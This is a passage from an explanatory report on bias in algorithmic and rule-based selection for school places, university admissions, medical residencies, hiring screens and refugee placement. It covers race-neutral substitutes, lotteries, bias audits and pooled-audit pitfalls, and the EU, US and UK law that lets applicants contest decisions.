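The proof also assumes that the groups have equal ability, which critics who defend merit will dispute. If the scores are correct and B is less well prepared, a school that admits equal shares of each group will admit weaker applicants. Selecting within groups means the school doesn't need to know how large the bias is, but it still has to decide whether the gap in scores is due to bias.

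### Ranking applicants without race

Since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, American colleges have had to remove race from any model that ranks applicants. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues simulated this change at a selective, engineering-focused university. They trained a model on three years of the university's decisions, used the model to rank the 15,540 applicants from 2022–23, and looked at the top fifth, whose applications staff would read first.

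| | All inputs | Without race | Without race, sex, family background or school type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities in the top fifth | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Low-income applicants | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| Applicants the university admitted or put on its waiting list | 47% | 49% | 46% |

Removing race raised the average test percentile in the top fifth from 97.0 to 97.8. On the SAT, that is roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490. Lee, Harvey and colleagues conclude that the university would lose much of its diversity for almost no gain in merit.

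The minority share fell by 33 percentage points, so at least a third of the group changed. Since the average rose by 0.8 percentiles across the whole group, the newcomers scored, on average, up to 2.4 percentiles higher than the people they replaced. This gap is still small, but about a third of applicants in recent years had not submitted scores, and tests are poor at separating candidates so close to the top. The other measure of merit depends on the university's own past decisions, which had taken race into account.

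Opponents of racial preferences use the same kind of data to ask why race affects the ranking so much. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (2026) argues that if a school selected only on academic ability, applicants at the same academic level would have the same chance whatever their race. At the school it studies, Hispanic applicants generally had better chances than Asian applicants at the same level. This is strong evidence that academic level was not the only criterion, but it can't show how much of the gap came from race itself, because medical schools also consider interviews, experience and many other factors.

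Enrolment has since changed in the direction the simulation predicted, but by less. Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, compared highly selective colleges with less selective ones, allowing for earlier trends. At highly selective private colleges in 2024, the ruling reduced the Black share of first-year students by 1.8 percentage points, or nearly a third, and the Hispanic share by 1.7 points. The share with federal grants for low-income students fell by 1.0 point. These results cover only one year. Colleges can still read about race in applicants' essays and change their other criteria, which may explain why the fall was smaller than in the simulation.

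### Neighbourhood and income as substitutes

Chicago's selective high schools no longer use race in admissions and now use applicants' addresses instead. Chicago Public Schools scores every census tract on six measures, including income, home ownership, adults' level of education and local school results, according to its *GoCPS Tier Process*. It then sorts the tracts into four tiers with about the same number of children in each. Under the policy adopted in 2022, 30 per cent of places go to the highest-scoring applicants in the city. The rest are split evenly among the tiers, with 17.5 per cent going to the highest-scoring applicants in each. If a tier has too few qualified applicants, the other tiers share its unfilled places. The policy therefore does little for a poor area where few children apply or reach the minimum score.

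According to Chalkbeat's *Chicago aims to revamp its admissions policy for selective enrollment schools*, 73 per cent of the places awarded by score alone went to the more affluent tiers. If "more affluent" means the top two tiers, they received about 57 per cent of all places (0.73 × 30 + 35).

Chicago fills the score-only places first, so a child from the poorest tier who wins one leaves a tier place for somebody else, as in the example with Hugo. Dur, Pathak and Sönmez (2016), in *Explicit vs. Statistical Preferential Treatment in Affirmative Action*, show that this order is best for the poorest tier if its applicants have systematically lower scores. They calculate that the order mattered about as much to that tier as the district's 2012 reduction in score-only places.

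An address is a crude proxy for both race and a particular child's disadvantage. Within a poor tier, places go to the children with the highest scores, who may well be the better-off ones. Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, estimate that considering race directly could have avoided about three-quarters of the fall in average entrance scores at the top schools. They found some race-neutral plans that were better than Chicago's, but none that restored earlier minority shares without substantially lowering entrance scores. If those scores understate what disadvantaged children can do, the real loss is smaller than the fall in scores suggests.

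Family income doesn't replace race well either. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (Xiang and Rubin, 2015) used records of American law students from the 1990s to simulate transferring the advantage that Black applicants had received to poorer applicants. The number of Black students at the most prestigious law schools fell dramatically. This would not be a failure for a school whose aim is to admit more poor students.

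The Manhattan Institute (2023), a conservative think tank, objects that officials often design such substitutes to reproduce the previous racial balance. Some evidence supports this. The University of California, Los Angeles, redesigned its admissions in 2006, while state law banned the use of race and protesters complained about low Black enrolment. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, found that within each racial group, the university's decisions then shifted towards applicants who resembled those from under-represented minorities, so applicants of every race could gain or lose from characteristics that stood in for race.

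Philadelphia's school district guarantees places at four selective schools to qualified pupils from six zip codes. It chooses the zip codes again each year, based on which areas are most under-represented. For 2027–28 it added two and dropped two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The rules for Philly's school selection process are changing again* (2026). Pupils in the dropped areas lost the guarantee even if their marks and circumstances had not changed.

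### Lotteries above a threshold

A school can set a minimum score and hold a lottery among everyone who reaches it, so applicants who already meet the minimum don't improve their chances by raising their scores further with tutoring. Chicago's magnet high schools use this method, with priority for siblings and separate lotteries for nearby families and for each tier.

The next table uses the example from the section on score correction. Ability runs from 0 to 1, B's scores are 0.8 times ability, and there are places for 20 per cent of applicants.

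| Rule | Share of A that gets in | Share of B that gets in | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 28.9% | 11.1% | 0.88 |
| Lottery above a score of 0.65 | 26.0% | 14.0% | 0.85 |
| Lottery above a score of 0.50 | 22.9% | 17.1% | 0.78 |
| Lottery among all applicants | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.50 |

The lottery gives everyone above the threshold the same chance, but the biased score still determines who reaches it. Lowering the threshold helps B but reduces the average ability of the intake. B's disadvantage disappears only when the school stops using the score altogether. A lottery also can't help people who never apply. If 5 per cent of the qualified applicants are from poor families, about 5 per cent of the winners will be too.

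The table supports defenders of strict ranking, who say that a lottery turns away better applicants for worse ones, but only as far as the ranking can tell applicants apart. Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained their model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same records. Only 9 per cent of applicants were almost always in the top fifth, and 60 per cent were almost always outside it. The other 31 per cent moved in and out depending on the sample, so in any one version more than half of the top fifth owed their position partly to chance. When the researchers removed race, the share of applicants who moved in and out rose to 42 per cent.

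A school that ranks applicants this way is already running a kind of lottery without telling them. It could instead admit the 9 per cent outright and draw lots among the 31 per cent. Some of those 31 per cent reached the top fifth far more often than others, so a draw weighted by how often each applicant did so would reflect the evidence better than an equal one.

### How the beneficiaries fare

Critics sometimes argue that admission preferences harm the students they are supposed to help. According to this "mismatch" hypothesis, students who get into a demanding school with weaker preparation learn less than they would have elsewhere.

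*Choice and Consequence*, by Angrist, Pathak and Zarate, compares applicants in Chicago just above and just below the cut-offs, who are alike except that one group received offers. Among applicants whom the tiers favoured, attending a selective school brought no gain in reading and lowered maths scores. The results were similar at more and less selective schools, and for applicants who were unlikely to have benefited from the tiers. These findings count against mismatch, because if weak preparation were the cause, the harm should have been greatest at the most selective schools. They count equally against the assumption that a place at one of these schools raises a child's test scores.

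California banned racial preferences at its public universities in 1998, and minority students then went to less demanding colleges. Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, followed applicants to the University of California from 1994 to 2002. After the ban, fewer minority students completed degrees, including degrees in science and engineering, and the decline was largest among those with weaker academic records. These results contradict the mismatch hypothesis, which predicts that minority students would do better at less demanding colleges and that those with weaker records would gain most.

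In the law school simulation, Xiang and Rubin estimate that racial preferences, compared with preferences based on class, had little effect on minority students' academic results. Their evidence is weaker than Bleemer's because they had to estimate how students would have done at schools they never attended.

None of these studies followed pupils from the Discovery Program or doctors who got an interview through a reserved place. New York could study its programme as Angrist and colleagues studied Chicago's, by comparing pupils who narrowly won a reserved place with those who narrowly missed one.

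## Finding bias and contesting a decision: audits, appeals and law

Officials usually have to compare many decisions to find a bias, but a rejected applicant normally sees only the decision in her own case. The country and what she applied for determine what she can learn and whether any law lets her challenge the result.

### Why one file proves little

Suppose a residency programme interviews 30 per cent of applicants from group A but, because of bias, only 21 per cent of equally good applicants from group B. Out of 100 applicants from group B, it rejects 79, but it would have rejected 70 of those anyway. The other nine miss an interview because of bias, but nobody could identify them by reading their files. The chance that bias explains any one of the 79 rejections is therefore 9/79, or about 11 per cent.

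A single file can show whether a decision was biased if it records the reason, but few systems produce records that explicit. A printout from the St George's program, for example, would have shown bias if it had listed the penalty for a non-European name.

### How auditors look for bias

The simplest audit compares selection rates. It needs every applicant's result and group, and preferably their qualifications. American employment regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and look more closely if this impact ratio is below 0.8, the "four-fifths rule". They also check whether chance could explain the gap:

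*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

In the residency example, the impact ratio is 0.70. With 100 applicants in each group, *z* is 1.46, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but with 400 in each, *z* rises to 2.92. A small programme could therefore discriminate every year without a statistically significant gap in any single year.

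Comparing error rates takes more data, including how rejected applicants would have done, which is seldom known. Data on group membership can also be hard to get. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, widened an exception that lets organisations use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

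An auditor with access to the software can instead change one detail of an application, such as the surname, and run it again. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, one changed score proves that the detail mattered for that file. Human readers are less consistent, so testing them takes many pairs of applications. This method can miss proxies. At St George's, for example, changing the surname but not the birthplace would have revealed only part of the penalty.

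A third method compares people on either side of a cut-off. Suppose software recommends everyone who scores at least 50, and staff then choose whom to interview. Applicants with 49 and 51 are nearly alike. If 10 per cent of those with 49 get an interview and 60 per cent of those with 51 do, the recommendation is deciding the result, even if staff believe they are choosing independently. Later performance can also reveal a double standard. If members of group B who only just got in do much better than members of group A who only just got in, the school probably demanded more of B. Both comparisons need the original scores and describe only people near the cut-off.

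### What a pooled audit can miss

A company that screens applicants for many employers can pass a bias audit as a whole even if every position it screens for would fail when audited separately. In this invented case, both positions disadvantage group B.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse position | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
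| Analyst position | 120 of 300 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both positions together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

The pooled rates match because most of B applied for the position that was easier to get. Both gaps are too large to be chance (*z* = 3.6 for each). Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes another way pooled rates can match, in which a tool favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and the two biases cancel out.

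In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found the problem in real data. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the threshold.

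When positions were tested separately, 10.6 per cent failed for Black applicants, 5.3 per cent for Asian applicants and 0.5 per cent for white applicants. These figures allow for positions that would fail by chance when a researcher tests hundreds. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed the test for them. Recommending Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the rate of the most selected group would have advanced about 41,000 more applications.

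Around 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this made them underestimate the problem, though people who state their race may differ from those who don't. The researchers don't know why the gaps arose, according to Stanford University (2026). The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Stanford HAI goes too far in its summary by saying that the tools increase racial bias, because the study doesn't show whom the same employers would have chosen without them.

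Overall figures can mislead in residency and school systems too. Thalamus's overall accuracy figure for Cortex could hide frequent errors in the grades it reports for one medical school, and the share of a district's students who get their first choice could hide a gap between groups in admission to its best schools.

The researchers also found that 4 per cent of people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation, more than if each model had judged them independently. They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections looked independent. But those applications were designed to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ, and a weak one would collect rejections even from firms that shared no software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality, so shared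 software may explain only part of the excess.

Their most useful technique was to run 939 applicants through all 495 models that were still usable. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, but applicants would have to apply widely to learn that some models rated them suitable.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that this data includes a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments. An applicant can therefore use an access request to find a wrong grade or an unexplained score, but she can't use it to get other applicants' files, which she would need to compare her case with theirs.

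Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions with serious consequences only on certain grounds, such as a law that authorises them. Where a decision rests on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also lets the person ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's credit scores, that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that an organisation might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to the auditor's method of changing one detail.

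The word "solely" leaves a large gap. In 2020, according to the UK's data protection regulator, Ofqual said its grading involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. An admissions score that a committee almost always follows might qualify, although the case concerned loans. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, allows more decisions to be fully automated, while keeping the rights to an explanation and to human intervention.

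American applicants have access to much less information. The federal law on education records, FERPA, covers only institutions a student has attended, so it gives a rejected applicant no right to see her file at the school that rejected her. This is partly why Chad Markey's experiment relied on software reconstructed from patents.

School places assigned by deferred acceptance are easier to check. If a district publishes the priority and lottery number of the lowest-ranked student each school admitted, a family can confirm that their child got the school they ranked highest among those whose cut-off the child met. This shows that the district followed its rules, but not that the rules are fair.

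Refugees can seldom contest a placement. Under Swiss asylum law, asylum seekers can challenge their assignment to a canton only on the ground that it breaches family unity. An asylum seeker who thought a model had assigned women to weaker cantons could not appeal for that reason.

### France's undisclosed rankings

Since 2018, French school-leavers have applied to higher education through a platform called Parcoursup. The government published the code of the national program that turns universities' rankings into offers. But each course ranks its own applicants, often with a spreadsheet or program that scores their marks, and the 2018 law that created Parcoursup shielded those local methods from disclosure to protect the secrecy of teachers' deliberations.

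The students' union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its method of ranking applicants. A court in Guadeloupe ordered disclosure in February 2019, but that June the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order. It held that only applicants could ask, and only about the criteria used for their own applications, after a decision. As a result, outsiders could not audit the rankings, and each applicant had only their own file to examine.

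The union then challenged the law itself. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld it on the condition that every institution publish a report after each admissions round on the criteria it had used and how far it had relied on algorithms. Such a report can show that a course considers an applicant's school, but without the weights and the applicants' data, nobody outside the institution can calculate how many places pupils from weak schools lose as a result.

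The universities' arguments for secrecy have some merit, but they are weak reasons not to publish the weights after offers have gone out. Applicants who know an exact formula can tailor their files to it, but most apply only once, so few could use weights published afterwards. Teachers may speak less freely if outsiders can read their discussions, which publishing the weights would not reveal.

### When human review works

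A reviewer can catch software errors and consider facts missing from the data. Swiss officers overruled recommendations because of family ties and medical needs, and a residency director who opens the transcript can spot a grade that Cortex misread.

Reviewers are much worse at noticing a pattern across a group, because they see one case at a time. They may also have no time to disagree with the software. The average position in the pymetrics study drew 2,404 applications, and the software would typically have advised against about 1,000 of them. Reading those would take about 170 hours at ten minutes each, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a negative recommendation as equivalent to rejection. They also cite research in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory choices than people working alone, although other studies found that such recommendations led to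 better or less conventional hires.

Reviewers may accept most recommendations because the recommendations are good, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that they are careless. The Swiss trial is more revealing, because officers accepted random recommendations as often as calculated ones. An agency could test its reviewers by including some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject before anyone acts on them.

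### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to uses it lists as "high-risk". Developers of these systems must examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for education, employment and migration. As of December 2026, they do not yet protect applicants. Systems already in use by the 2027 date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

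The list of high-risk AI systems includes those that decide admission or assign people to schools and vocational training. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a municipality that automatically assigns pupils by address, siblings and school capacity. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft came out on 19 May and was open for comment until 23 June.

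It is less clear whether plain deferred acceptance counts as AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the earlier three-school example fits that description fairly well. But the 2026 amendment's list of AI technologies includes systems based on "search and optimisation".

The draft would also exempt software that only extracts and organises the contents of applications. A European equivalent of Cortex might be exempt for the part that copies grades, even though a wrong grade can lose an applicant an interview. Its percentiles and badge for academic interest look more like evaluation, which the exemption doesn't cover.

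The migration category, as written, doesn't cover refugee placement. It covers four uses: lie detection, assessing the risk a person poses, identifying people, and examining applications for asylum, visas or residence. A placement tool does none of these, because it chooses a town for someone whose right to stay is already settled. The examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page don't mention placement either. The Commission can revise its examples, but the draft states that the Act's list of uses is exhaustive, and adding a use requires a formal legal act.

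Another high-risk category covers public authorities' decisions on essential services, and the draft includes software that prioritises applicants for particular units of social housing. A tool that matched refugees to social housing as well as to towns could therefore be high-risk. One that only recommended a canton or municipality probably would not be, and Switzerland is outside the EU in any event.

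Adding a human reviewer does not take a use off the list. The Act is stricter on this point than Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not cover decisions with real human involvement.

### American law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. These include public schools, most universities and teaching hospitals, and the agencies that resettle refugees.

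In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. In 2007 the Court had already stopped school districts in Seattle and Louisville from using individual pupils' race to assign places. Reserving places by income or neighbourhood remains possible, but the Court warned universities in 2023 not to achieve indirectly what its ruling forbids. Courts have so far tended to ask about motive. Federal appeals courts upheld race-neutral changes to admissions at selective high schools in Virginia and Boston, and the Supreme Court declined to review those rulings. In 2024 another appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that New York had expanded the Discovery Program to reduce the number of Asian American pupils.

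Officials have narrowed the law on unintended effects. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, effective 10 December 2025. It had been there for over 50 years. The department argues that Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination. It will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims, according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change in June.

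The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private citizens have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Each department has its own regulations, so a school's position also depends on the Education Department's. Deducting points for foreign surnames, as St George's did, would still be illegal under Title VI. A rule that used pupils' addresses and harmed minority pupils as a result would be much harder to challenge without evidence of intent.

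The government's advice is not entirely consistent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the attorney general's July 2025 guidance recommended that federally funded organisations evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. These organisations therefore still have a reason to run the audit, if only to avoid being accused of deliberately using a proxy for race.

Residency applicants have stronger protection because residents are also employees. Title VII of the same Act covers employment, and since 1991 it has expressly covered disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal that provision. An applicant who shows a significant gap can still lose if the hospital shows that its criterion is job-related and necessary. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, as Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability From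 Title VI* recounts, so she may have to bring the case herself.

Some states have added rules on automated decisions, mostly for employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring or selection for training, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. These rules could apply to residency programmes in both states, but not to school assignment or refugee placement.

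### British law

The Equality Act 2010 still prohibits indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. A rule is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act covers schools, universities, employers and most public functions, though it has exceptions for immigration. Public authorities must also consider equality when they design a policy.

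In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court made statistical evidence more useful by holding that claimants don't have to explain why a test produces a gap between groups. Ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40 per cent of the white rate, and nobody knew why. The ruling would help people like the pymetrics applicants, since the researchers can't explain the gaps in their results either. The employer can still try to justify the test.

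Poverty isn't a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, so a rule like Ofqual's exception for small classes could favour private schools without breaking the Act, unless it also put a protected group at a disadvantage.

### Which rules reach which setting

| | School places | Refugee placement | Medical residencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if the system counts as AI | Probably not | Yes in the EU, as training or recruitment |
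| GDPR rights of access | Yes | Yes | Yes in the EU |
| US Title VI | Intent; unintended effects depend on each department's rules | Same as for schools | Same as for schools |
| US Title VII | No | No | Yes, including unintended effects |
| UK Equality Act | Yes | Yes, with immigration exceptions | Yes |

The EU's AI Act doesn't help a European doctor who applies to an American hospital. The Act applies to providers who put systems on the EU market, even if the providers are based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. But an American residency programme that screens applicants in the United States isn't using the software in the EU.

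Of the three groups, refugees have the least protection. The EU's AI Act probably does not cover the tools that place them, American law offers little protection against unintended discriminatory effects, and refugees often have no right to appeal. The harm from a bad placement can also be harder to undo than the harm from a missed residency interview, especially where the law restricts refugees from moving.

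### Voluntary principles and binding duties

In February 2024 the AAMC brought together seven specialists in data science, organisational psychology and residency selection to write principles for the use of AI in medical selection. They met several times over six months to review other industries' standards before drafting. The association says it will build the principles into all its own uses of AI. Residency programmes face no penalty for ignoring them, and applicants can't enforce them.

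Professional guidance can cover details that legislation rarely mentions. The AAMC advises referees who use AI to draft letters to compare the drafts for differences in how they describe applicants from different backgrounds. This is a sensible check on a known problem, and a hospital could adopt it immediately.

Binding duties can fail too. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit, but it sets no minimum impact ratio. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers, so an audit could comply and still miss gaps like those in the pymetrics data.

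The AI Act, as amended in 2026, lets national bodies that enforce equality law obtain the documents that regulators hold on an AI system. Where necessary, regulators must request missing documents from the system's developer or user. A rejected applicant could complain to an equality body, which could examine records that she has no right to see.
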